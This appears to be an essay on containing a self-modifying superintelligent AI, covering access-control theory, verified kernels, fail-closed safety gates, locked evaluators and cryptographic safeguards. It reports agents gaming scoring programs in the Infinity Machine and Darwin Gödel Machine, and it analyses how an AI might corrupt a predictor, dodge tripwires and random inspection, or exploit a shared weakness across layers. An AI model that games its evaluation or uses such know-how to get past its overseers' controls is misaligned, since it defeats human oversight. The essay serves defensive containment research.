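Harrison and colleagues did not think their result should discourage people who verify operating systems, since it does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They compared this to programming language design, where no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers routinely choose grammars they can show to be unambiguous.

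#### A restricted system with a quick answer

In the same year, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts, Jones and colleagues presented a system in which anyone can answer the safety question in time proportional to the system's size. This is the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph, with arrows showing who holds which rights over what, and has four rules:

- Take: a party with the *take* right over another may copy any right that the other holds.
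- Grant: a party with the *grant* right over another may give it any right the party holds itself.
- Create: a party may make a new object and hold rights over it.
- Remove: a party may give up a right.

If everything in the graph can act, party x can obtain a right over y exactly when some party z already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects x to z. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because the theorem assumes that all the parties cooperate and may create go-betweens. The conditions are more complicated if the graph includes passive objects such as files. Following the arrows is enough to check whether x can obtain the right.

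Suppose that only a staff account holds the right to change the evaluator, and that no chain of take or grant arrows connects that account to any of the laboratory's modules. Then the modules cannot acquire that right, alone or together, however many helpers they create and however long they plan. Even a superintelligence with a perfect self-model could not acquire it, because the theorem covers every sequence of moves it could choose.

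The theorem applies only to a system that follows those four rules. Designers who want finer grading will be tempted to add rights that expire, rights that depend on other rights, and approvals that need more signatures on some days than others. Each addition may be reasonable, but finer grading strengthens containment only while the rules are simple enough to analyse, and enough additions can leave a system that nobody can check.

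The level "change with approval" is a good test of this. In one version, an approved planner temporarily receives the right to rewrite itself. Rights therefore keep entering and leaving the matrix, and the staff have to consider what else the planner might do while it holds that right. In a simpler version, the planner never receives the right. It submits a text, and the enforcer installs it if the staff have signed it. The modules' rights then never change, so none can leak.

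### A kernel with a proof

A guarantee about a set of rules is worth little if the software that enforces them has bugs. The best-known answer is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel with as much as possible moved out of it. According to the seL4 project's white paper, it is the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked, code-level proof of correctness. It uses capabilities, and it can isolate a complete operating system such as Linux by running it as a guest.

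seL4's correctness proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, described the kernel's permissions with a version of the take-grant model. They proved that the safety question can always be answered in that model, and showed how to set up subsystems that cannot gain access to anything outside. Their work concerned an abstract description of the kernel, and *seL4 Enforces Integrity* extends a related result to the C code. It covers integrity, which means that no program can alter information without the authority to write to it, and authority confinement, which means that no program can spread authority without explicit authority to do so.

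Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that, to the extent that a system is formally secure, its security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". This matters for superintelligence because even an attacker that can find mistakes people missed cannot find one where a proof has shown there are none.

This holds only within the limits of the proof, and Peterson and colleagues stress that the proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware. A chip might have a design flaw, or its manufacturer might have built in a secret way around its protections. They suggest running an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips, with a different random layout on each, so that nobody could tamper with most of them in advance. They estimate that this would make processors at least ten times slower, when a 3% slowdown is often enough to deter buyers.

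The original correctness proof also assumed that a small amount of code was correct, including the kernel's startup code and its assembly code. Devices that can write directly to the computer's memory need separate controls, and the secrecy proofs do not cover leaks through timing. Lampson's example of a program that signals through the load it puts on the machine would therefore remain a concern.

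The most ordinary limit is configuration. The kernel enforces the permissions it receives at the start, so if the staff accidentally gave the planner the right to change the evaluator, seL4 would enforce that right as reliably as any other. The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so running a badly written gatekeeper on seL4 would not fix its flaws.

### What cheap proofs change

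The first correctness proof for seL4 covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including research on the methods. Effort on that scale kept machine-checked proof out of most software.

AI has since written very large proofs within weeks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reported that its agents had written the first such proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

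Nobody has to trust an AI that writes such a proof, because a small program checks every step and rejects false ones, however persuasive they look. AI-written proofs could make it practical to verify the gatekeeper, the memory check and the tool interface as well as the kernel, and to repeat the work after every update. Designers could also require the laboratory system to supply a proof with each change it proposes. With a superintelligence writing these proofs, the gatekeeper would reject fewer harmless improvements because it could not verify them.

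People still have to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, but there is no agreed formula for "this planner will not do anything the staff would object to". Staff can specify that a furnace must stay below 900°C or that no module may write to the evaluator, and a proof can cover those conditions exactly. If they ask an AI to write a longer specification, they have to read it very carefully, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass every check.

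Proofs that are easy to produce still depend on the assumptions about hardware, and they add the proof checker to the trusted core. They also do not overturn the undecidability results, which concern methods that must work in every case.

### Does computability theory rule containment out?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that undecidability rules out containment. They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and can act on the world. They assume it can run any program. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

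Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always returns the right answer. Alfonseca and colleagues show that none exists by applying the argument behind Rice's theorem to harm. Their program HaltHarm runs a computation T in isolation and does something harmful if T finishes, so a procedure that could always predict harm could also predict whether any given computation finishes, which is impossible.

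The proof is correct, but it depends on a demanding definition of containment. The strategy has to block everything harmful and also permit everything harmless. If designers give up the second half, the contradiction disappears. A gate can follow this rule:

- approve a request if the checker verifies, within N steps, a proof that the request complies with the policy
- refuse it otherwise.

If someone submits HaltHarm with a computation T that nobody understands, the gate receives no valid proof and refuses. If T would have run forever, the refusal was unnecessary but harmless. Provided the gate's policy and checker are sound, its only mistakes are refusals of safe programs.

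In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan also objects that the containment program would be unusable, because people would not know whether it was still analysing a threat or had already stopped the AI. A limit of N steps deals with this because the gate always answers by then, with silence counting as a refusal.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, answers the paper on different grounds. It observes that engineers need to predict only the particular programs they build, and can build them to be predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also sees no reason a superintelligent AI would have to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people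 want it to solve are not arbitrary. It accepts that complex programs may still have serious unintended consequences.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop. No procedure can identify them in general. When the paper came out, even the five-state case was open, because nobody could show that about 40 unusual machines would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a machine-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

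Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence that takes in the whole state of the world and works on epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. This objection would be strong against a gate that had to analyse the entire AI, but the laboratory's gatekeeper only has to examine requests, such as a furnace setting or the text of a change. Moon and Varshney's proof about outside actions also made no assumptions about the AI that produced them. Even so, a gate that refuses whatever it cannot verify may refuse much of what made a superintelligence worth building, and its owners will be under pressure to loosen it.

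They also acknowledge that an approximate test for harm could have an arbitrarily small error rate. But a test that is wrong about one program in a million could still be wrong about every program a superintelligence submits, because the superintelligence might look for exactly the programs on which the test fails. A gate that requires proof is better protected against this search, because it wrongly approves a request only if the policy, the checker or the hardware is faulty.

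### A safety kernel for AI agents

Engineers have begun to put AI systems behind gates that refuse by default. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe one made by their company, ARYA Labs. They call an AI system "escapable" if it can reach enough of the software that runs it to bypass, disable or rewrite the controls on it. This depends much more on how the parts are arranged than on how intelligent the system is. If the laboratory's gatekeeper were a function inside the planner's own program, even a mediocre planner would be escapable.

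Dobrin and Chmiel set out four properties that a control needs if it is to bind such a system:

- **Separation.** The control runs as a separate process, and the system cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
- **A single path.** Every action with real consequences passes through the control before it takes effect, and there is no other route.
- **Failing closed.** If the control gives no answer or an invalid one, the action does not happen. If the control is missing at the start, the AI does not start, and if contact is lost later, the AI stops taking consequential actions.
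- **Signed evidence.** Each approval leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control itself does not hold.

Separation and the single path correspond to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor resist tampering and check every access. Failing closed means that disabling the gatekeeper would bring no advantage, since the laboratory would stop too. But a furnace may not be safe to abandon halfway through a run, so the staff would need a simple shutdown routine that works without the AI. The signed log would let the staff find out if a corrupted gatekeeper had approved something it should have refused, but it would not prevent the approval.

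ARYA Labs uses the kernel to govern a world model that modifies its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a replica of that system, with an adversary they built to try to escape. The adversary attempted 1,000 self-modifications. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked another 300, including harmless ones.

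These results come from the kernel's makers, who had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it. They describe the test as evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, and they assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. A superintelligence would presumably try attacks they had not thought of, so the proofs should count for more than the number of refusals.

The proofs are narrow, however. Dobrin and Chmiel proved the fail-closed rule for an abstract model of the gates and for one function in the working code. That function decides whether a request may go ahead after recent failures to reach the kernel, and it has only twelve possible combinations of inputs. They tested the code that evaluates the policy, signs approvals and maintains the log, but did not prove it correct. The kinds of proofs AI can now write might close much of this gap.

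They also acknowledge that the kernel has no formal policy on which self-modifications to permit. It can ensure that each change is authorized, but somebody still has to decide which changes to authorize. They consider the design necessary but not sufficient for self-modifying systems, since the policy itself might change by a route that the kernel does not monitor.

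## Does locking the critical parts protect them if others can change?

A verified kernel can guarantee that the laboratory system never writes to its evaluator. The system could still stop pursuing what the staff built the evaluator to reward, because the evaluator only scores the predictions that another module gives it.

### The 2012 argument about protected rings

This problem came up in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI as a tool that displays plans for people to use or ignore, the way Google Maps displays routes. Yudkowsky replied that such a tool might still mislead its users if misleading answers scored well. A commenter called Strange7 then proposed hardwiring the tool to be naive about how easily it could manipulate people.

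Yudkowsky objected to the word "hardwiring", because a programmer cannot write one line of code more forcefully than another. Strange7 answered that programmers can make some code harder to change than the rest, such as the code in an operating system's innermost protection ring. Yudkowsky asked which ring would hold the part of the AI that chooses what to tell the user. Strange7 said that this covered almost every part of the AI that nobody had invented yet, and Yudkowsky replied that this was the problem with using rings.

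The designers of an operating system know what its kernel has to do, so they can keep it small. But an AI may draw on everything it knows when it chooses what to say or do, so designers can't move that choice into a small protected core without moving most of the AI there too.

### What an altered predictor does to a locked evaluator

Another commenter imagined a finer division, with the utility function in ring 0, input and output in ring 1, and plans in ring 3. Someone replying in the same thread explained why locking the utility function would not be enough.

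Let W be the predictor, so that W(a) is the outcome it expects from action a, and let U be the locked evaluator. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(W(a)).

Suppose the laboratory can run one of two experiments. Experiment A would produce an alloy that scores 10 under U, and experiment B one that scores 2. B ranks higher than A under a rival goal, Q.

| Predictor | Score for A's predicted result | Score for B's predicted result | Experiment chosen | Score the real result deserves |
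|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 10 | 2 | A | 10 |
| Altered | 0 | 10 | B | 2 |

The altered predictor works out the real consequences of both experiments and finds that B ranks higher under Q. It then reports an excellent result for B and a worthless one for the other experiment. U scores both reports correctly, so the system runs B.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. As long as U scores some outcomes above others, a predictor can predict a good outcome for whichever action Q prefers and a bad one for every other action. The lock on U then affects the altered system's predictions but not its actions. The laboratory's brittle alloys were an accidental case of the same fault, in which the meaning of "strength" in the world model had changed unnoticed.

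The commenter imagined altering the predictor from outside the system. A system that made every decision with U and a fair predictor would not alter its own predictor, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its utility function.

The danger therefore comes from mistakes, outsiders, and modules with goals of their own. The last matters most for systems built from trained networks, because training may have given the planner preferences that nobody wrote into U.

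### Can the staff check the predictor?

One participant suggested testing the predictor on cases with known answers and drastically cutting the system's utility if the predictor failed any, but thought this was probably too weak. A harmful alteration could preserve the predictor's answers on the test cases and change all the others, and adding more tests would take time and make the system less flexible.

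This check is better at catching a predictor that misreports often than one that misreports rarely. Suppose the staff use 300 secret cases, chosen at random. A predictor that misreports one case in a hundred would pass them all only about 5% of the time. One that misreports one case in a million would pass more than 99.9% of the time, even though the case it misreports might be the most important one.

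The laboratory has a better test, because it can compare each prediction with what the furnace produces. The altered predictor predicted a result worth 10 from experiment B, but the staff would find one worth 2. They would never learn that the prediction for A was also false, because the system would not run A. They could catch this kind of error by running a few rejected experiments, chosen at random.

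Both comparisons happen after the experiment. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a wasted batch of metal, but it's no use for an action that the staff must never get wrong.

### How much would designers have to lock?

Designers could lock the world model as well, but then the laboratory couldn't learn from its experiments. As a compromise, they could lock the learning procedure and let the measurements accumulate. The laboratory's access matrix already helps, since it allows the world model to read only measurements and prevents every module from altering them.

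The planner would still have some influence, because the experiments it proposes affect which measurements the world model learns from and determine which options the evaluator sees. Suppose the planner never proposes A and offers only B and a third experiment that U scores at 1. An honest predictor and evaluator will then choose B. To prevent this, the staff would have to protect the planner too, or compare its proposals with a list from another source.

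Protecting the evaluator therefore tends to require protecting everything that feeds into it, which in the laboratory is nearly the whole system. Locking all of it would work, but the system could then hardly improve itself.

Some participants defended rings for a more modest purpose, preventing accidents. A commenter called Johnicholas compared them to a lid over a button that fires explosive bolts. A person has to lift the lid before pressing the button, so one careless movement won't fire the bolts.

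Yudkowsky called this reasonable, but pointed out that it supported a weaker conclusion and warned against relying on such barriers as the main guarantee of safety. Strange7 accepted the weaker conclusion and said the original claim was only that the restriction would be a good start, though it might not be sufficient. The comparison also applies only to accidents, not to a system searching for a way past both barriers.

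Strange7 didn't want the utility function in ring 0, because utility functions are complicated and any mistake in ring 0 can crash the whole system. Strange7 proposed that ring 0 instead hold a "small, stupid, reliable subroutine" that stops the AI from making itself unstable or widening its own access. Yudkowsky asked how Strange7 could know the subroutine was small without knowing what was in it.

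Strange7 gave the subroutine two very different jobs. A small program can stop a system from widening its own access, as the proofs about seL4 and the take-grant model show. But by Rice's theorem, no program of any size can always determine whether a change would make an AI unstable.

A locked rule can also work badly when the modules around it don't take it into account. One commenter imagined patching a chess program so that it always rescued a threatened bishop first, unless its king was in check. Yudkowsky replied that the program's search would still assume the opponent had no special interest in the bishop. A strong player would notice the habit and keep threatening the piece. The commenter had only meant that the program would not rebel against the patch, and the two largely agreed. Similarly, if the laboratory had a locked temperature limit that its planner didn't account for, the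 planner would keep proposing runs that the limit cut short.

### Blocking bad changes and allowing good ones

Rings are useful for self-modification only if they stop bad changes and let good ones through. One participant considered a rule that would block changes to the input and output software if they raised the system's utility enormously. This might stop an AI from feeding itself false signals that someone was pressing its reward button. But replacing a bad plan with a brilliant one also raises utility enormously, so a rule based only on the size of the gain would treat both changes the same way.

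The participant described the problem in terms borrowed from medical testing. A gate's sensitivity is the share of bad changes it blocks, and its specificity is the share of good changes it allows. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful:

| Gate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful changes allowed | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 95% | 1 | About 50 |
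| Strict | 99% | 60% | 0.1 on average | 396 |

The strict gate is a tenth as likely to allow a harmful change, but it refuses eight times as many harmless ones. Even with the lenient gate, about 85% of the refusals are mistakes. Staff who review the refusals will mostly see harmless changes refused, which will tempt them to loosen the gate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Existing systems that edit themselves provide some evidence about which parts designers lock. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software and tests the result. The agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

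In each round, a selection program picks a version of the agent. That version studies records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier versions, even if it scores lower than its parent. The selection program favours versions that score well and have few descendants, but every version keeps some chance of selection because a weak one may have strong descendants.

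The agent may change its tools, instructions and working methods, but not the language model's weights or the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left editing that process to future work.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better editing tools, a way to handle long texts and a form of peer review, and these features also helped with other language models. The gains were smaller when the original agent wrote all the changes or when each version had to build on the one just before it.

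The rule for joining the archive tests whether a version works and can keep modifying itself, but not whether the agent's goals have stayed the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that higher coding scores meant a better ability to improve, and relied on isolated test environments and human oversight for safety. The locks also did not stop the system from gaming its evaluation, which is known as reward hacking. Ganesan (2026) notes in *Infinity Machine* that the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers documented this kind of behaviour on its own tests.

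Later systems have fewer locks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a problem. A gate that inspected each version only before it started would miss changes made mid-task.

### The Infinity Machine

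Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the Infinity Machine in 2026 to work on research problems whose answers a program can check. It has two parts, the genome and the kernel. The genome contains everything the system may change about itself: its prompts, tools, skills, stored advice and the procedure by which it proposes changes. The kernel contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, records, spending limits and the gate that changes to the genome must pass. No agent can write to the kernel. Ganesan's principle was that the genome should contain nothing that would let the system alter its own grade.

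A proposed change has to pass several checks:

- It may alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
- It may not lower the score by more than 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), either on tasks the system has used for development or on tasks held back from it.
- It may not raise the cost above 1.5 times that of the current version.
- If it raises the score by more than 0.3, a person has to review it first.

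The last check resembles the 2012 suggestion about suspiciously large gains. It avoids much of the difficulty by sending changes with such gains to a person instead of refusing them.

The kernel's scoring method also addresses part of the objection about altered predictors. The kernel runs an agent's solution in a fresh environment and scores the result, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did. Since the system can't edit anything between the solution and the score, it would gain nothing by making false predictions. This works because the solutions are things like circuits and programs, which the kernel can test safely before anyone uses them. The materials laboratory could not safely test a dangerous experiment by running it first.

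Over six days in October 2026, the Infinity Machine improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information. None of these improvements came from self-modification. The system submitted only one change of its own to the gate, which consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from its agents' notes. The advice raised its score on the development tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left its perfect score on the held-back tasks unchanged, but it made the system 2.02 times as expensive to run, so the gate rejected the change. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Several results did depend on changes that Ganesan made by hand.

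The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal while accepting nearly any version that still worked, whereas the Infinity Machine had a strict gate and accepted no changes. The two had different tasks, and a single rejected change is weak evidence of how well a gate works. Still, the contrast fits the trade-off between stopping bad changes and allowing good ones.

#### When the lock holds but the score is wrong

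The Infinity Machine's agents gamed its scoring programs four times, usually within one round of work. In a search for new planets, for example, agents filled their lists with doubtful signals that the scoring formula happened to reward. Of 104 recorded attempts in the main set of problems, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from a flaw in the scoring program that Ganesan later corrected.

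None of this required access to the kernel. The agents found answers that scored well but were not what Ganesan wanted, and locking the scoring programs did not prevent this. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole or their intention to use it in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape from the test environment, but did not search the records systematically for one.

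In another run, an AI agent wrote the scoring scale itself and got it backwards. The task was to find a small sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of 31 items in order. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The system's automatic checks tested whether the scoring program could identify valid networks but not whether it scored smaller ones higher, so they missed the error, and the program was locked with the scale reversed. No agent found a network of 179, and the mistake did no harm.

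### How much evidence should a gate require?

A gate that judges each change separately can let small losses build up. Under the Infinity Machine's limits, five changes that each made the system 1.5 times as expensive would leave it about 7.6 times as expensive as the original. Comparing every new version with the original as well as the current one would prevent this.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose the laboratory's staff want to exclude any planner that fails more than once in a thousand uses, and they accept a new planner if it completes enough trials without a fault. If each bad planner has a 5% chance of passing, a system that can submit as many planners as it likes will eventually get a bad one through, even if it isn't trying to.

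The staff can instead set a limit on the risk from all proposals together. They could allow half of the total risk for the first proposal, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. Let δ be the total risk and p the failure rate they want to exclude. The number of faultless trials they need for proposal k is then about

(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2) / p.

With δ at 5% and p at one in a thousand, the first proposal needs about 3,700 trials, the tenth about 9,900 and the hundredth about 72,000. Each later proposal needs roughly 700 more trials than the one before.

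This limit holds however cleverly the system chooses its proposals, provided the staff test each one on new random cases that the system could not foresee and that resemble later use. Making the cases resemble later use is hard, since a planner might behave differently once it was in use. Because each proposal needs new test cases, the staff also have a reason to limit how many changes the system may propose.

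The total covers only the kind of failure that the trials measure. It doesn't include the risk that a new planner will make harmful changes more likely later. The Huxley Gödel Machine is a step towards measuring that risk because it scores a version by its descendants, but the score reflects how well they perform, not how safe they are.

### Should the goals stay locked for ever?

Some researchers want a self-modifying AI's ethics to improve as it develops. Ben Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, argues that such an AI could, with the right design and education, achieve a more reflective ethics than human minds can. Goertzel offers a framework called GOLEM as one suitable design, but holds that the system would also need the right experiences as it grew, and goals that benefit people broadly instead of serving particular groups.

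Locking a system's evaluator, the part that scores its goals, also locks in any mistakes its designers made. An evaluator that can adapt may correct those mistakes, but each change can alter the standard for judging the next one. In the laboratory, a slightly altered evaluator might approve a further change that the original would have refused, and after enough steps the system could be pursuing something no one chose.

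The staff can partly avoid both problems by locking the evaluator so that they can change it but the system can't. The Infinity Machine's history suggests that they would need to change it often. Ganesan's scoring program for the planet search went through at least five versions, and the one for a computer-chip problem needed four corrections before Ganesan could trust its scores.

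## Which layers still work when the system knows how they are built?

The laboratory's locks and tests have to work against a system that may know their design in full. Cryptographers have long planned for such an opponent. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that the method behind a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This requirement grew into Kerckhoffs's principle. Under this principle, a sound system stays secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

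The principle works because a key is easier to keep secret and replace than a design. Many people have to know a design, and replacing it can take years. A key is a short random number that a few people hold and can replace in minutes. The difference is even larger for a contained superintelligence, because working out the whole design would give it no clue to a number that someone picked at random and locked in a safe.

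Designers can hide the barriers' details from the AI, as Babcock and colleagues advised, without violating Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrecy slows an opponent who has to work out the design, but designers shouldn't count a layer as secure if it would fail without that secrecy.

### What does each layer need to hide?

Some layers do not depend on secrecy. Suppose each of the laboratory's furnaces has a thermal fuse, a piece of metal that melts at a fixed temperature and breaks the circuit. If all the furnace's current passes through the fuse, the system gains nothing by knowing its exact melting point. Similarly, a computer with no network card has no network connection to misuse, however well the system understands it, though the laboratory still needs some way to get its results out.

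Signed approvals need one secret, the staff's signing key. The system can study every line of the enforcer that checks the signatures, because the enforcer doesn't contain that key. The staff could also split the key between two people, so that neither can approve a change alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Let the key be a number S. The staff choose a random number a and calculate

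first share = S + a

second share = S + 2a,

where the sums wrap round at a large prime number, much as hours wrap round at twelve. Anyone with both shares can subtract the first from the second to get a, and then work out S. One share alone reveals nothing, because every possible S fits it with exactly one value of a. A superintelligence with one share could only guess.

Hidden tests and tripwires, by contrast, work only while the system doesn't know certain things about them. If the system learns which cases the staff use to test new planners, a perfect score shows only that the planner does well on those cases. If it knows where a tripwire is, the tripwire will still catch accidents, but probably not a deliberate attempt to get past it. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also fails once the system works out the missing knowledge for itself.

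The staff can often replace a secret design with a secret key. If they draw the test cases at random after the system has submitted its planner, the system may be unable to prepare for those particular cases even if it knows exactly how they are drawn. Random inspection can do the same for tripwires. Suppose the staff carefully examine 5% of the system's requests, chosen by a physical source of randomness. A forbidden plan that took 20 requests would have a 36% chance of avoiding every inspection, and one that took 100 would have a 0.6% chance. Inspection helps only if the staff can recognise a harmful request, and a plan that needed a single request would usually get through.

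### Safeguards built on limits

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building safeguards on limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. The essay summarises their 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They look for such limits in the theory of computation, information theory and the physical world. They present the idea as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test.

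The approach comes from security engineering. The limits provide the primitives, the basic building blocks of a secure system. Protocols determine how the primitives work together, and practices keep the result usable for people. Designers use a threat model to define exactly what the attacker can do, so they can judge whether the system is secure enough against that attacker rather than an all-powerful one.

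In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, and by the end it can invent new physics. As the threat grows, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a list of random digits, as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. Alice adds one pad digit to each digit of the message and drops any tens, so a 7 in the message and a 5 on the pad become a 2. Bob subtracts the same pad digit to recover the 7. If AIvan intercepts the 2, it cannot rule out any digit, because each possible digit has exactly one pad digit that would have produced a 2. For the message as a whole,

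P(message | intercepted text) = P(message),

which means that after seeing the text, AIvan knows no more about what Alice wrote than before, apart from the length. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. The proof counts possibilities, so it holds against an opponent of any intelligence. However, the pad must be random and secret, and Alice and Bob can never reuse it. They also need a safe way to deliver as many random digits as they will ever send.

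Critics of the RAND report object that several of the safeguards it favours have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. The critics also doubt that, if AI improved suddenly, there would be time for the repeated security reviews the approach requires. And since the report is about protecting national infrastructure, its recommendations would have to work at thousands of sites, possibly against weapons nobody has thought of yet.

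One reply is that Stuxnet didn't overcome any limit of physics. The plant's isolation was incomplete because people and equipment still moved in and out. That reply works for the primitives but not for the practices, where most real failures occur and where a cleverer attacker has the most to gain. The other two objections are weaker against a single laboratory. Its staff can build the safeguards before they switch the system on, and they have a limited number of doors, cables and machines to check.

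Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who also do not promise a perfect defence, want each safeguard to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and to make detection more likely, so that people can respond.

### When a hard problem turns out to be easy

A long enough key protects ordinary encryption and digital signatures from an attacker who tries every possible key, because the search would take too much energy. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if a conventional computer in deep space spent only the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing one bit on each guess, trying every key would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 100 billion billion years.

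But an attacker who finds a shortcut in the mathematics doesn't need to guess. For most schemes in use, the main evidence that no shortcut exists is that capable people have looked for one and failed, which is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would find.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now in use on the internet. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems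 to those standards, and now plan to do it in the first half of 2027.

This matters for every layer of containment that assumes some problem is hard. If the laboratory's signatures used an affected scheme, the enforcer could work exactly as its designers had proved and still accept an approval that no member of staff had given. If the same scheme protected the logs and the link to the furnaces, those layers would fail too. The one-time pad, Shamir's shares and the thermal fuse are not affected, because none of them depends on a problem being hard.

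Moving to the post-quantum standards would fix the present weaknesses, but the new standards also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The staff could require two signatures on each approval, based on unrelated mathematics, so that a single discovery would not be enough to forge one.

They could also do without hard problems altogether, as cryptographers have known since the 1970s. The staff and the enforcer share a list of random pairs of numbers, (a, b). To approve a change, the staff treat its text as a number m and send the enforcer the text with the tag

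a × m + b,

which wraps round at a large prime p. They then cross that pair off the list. (Long texts need a slightly more elaborate formula.) Even if the system has seen the tag on one text, it has only a one in p chance of guessing the right tag for another text under the same pair. If p has 40 digits, the chance is negligible for an attacker of any intelligence. The drawback is that the enforcer now has to keep the list secret, whereas a program that checks ordinary signatures has no secret to lose.

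Anthropic and OpenAI point out that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Containment designers could similarly use strong AIs to look for flaws in their barriers. But this would test the barriers only against the strongest AI available, which may be much weaker than the one they are meant to hold.

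### How much does each layer add?

A layer that sometimes fails may still be worth having. Suppose the laboratory has four layers, each of which fails to stop one harmful attempt in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts.

Reliability engineers allow for common-cause failures by estimating β, the share of each layer's failures that comes from a shared cause. With n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that they all fail is about

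βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the shared cause defeats every layer at once, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. If β is one tenth, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100, and the second term hardly matters.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all four layers fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
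| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1% | About 1 in 900 | 10% |
| 10% | About 1 in 100 | 64% |
| 50% | About 1 in 20 | 99% |

With a common share of 10%, a fifth layer of the same quality would make almost no difference, but halving the common share would cut the risk to about one in 200. The staff should therefore look for what their layers have in common before adding another.

The last column assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. That would be wrong if the shared cause were a single permanent flaw that any attempt would expose. If there were a 1% chance that the design contained such a flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be less than 2%. A superintelligence would probably try something different each time, so the true figure for a common share of 10% might be closer to 64%.

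#### Why an informed system is worse than an accident

These figures treat harmful attempts as accidents, which happen without regard to where the barriers are weak. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans for a forbidden change, and each of the four layers independently misses 1,000 of them. On average, one plan gets past all four. An attempt made at random would use that plan one time in 10,000, but a system that understood all four layers could pick it out. Its knowledge would then act as a shared cause of failure, even though the layers would be no more alike than before.

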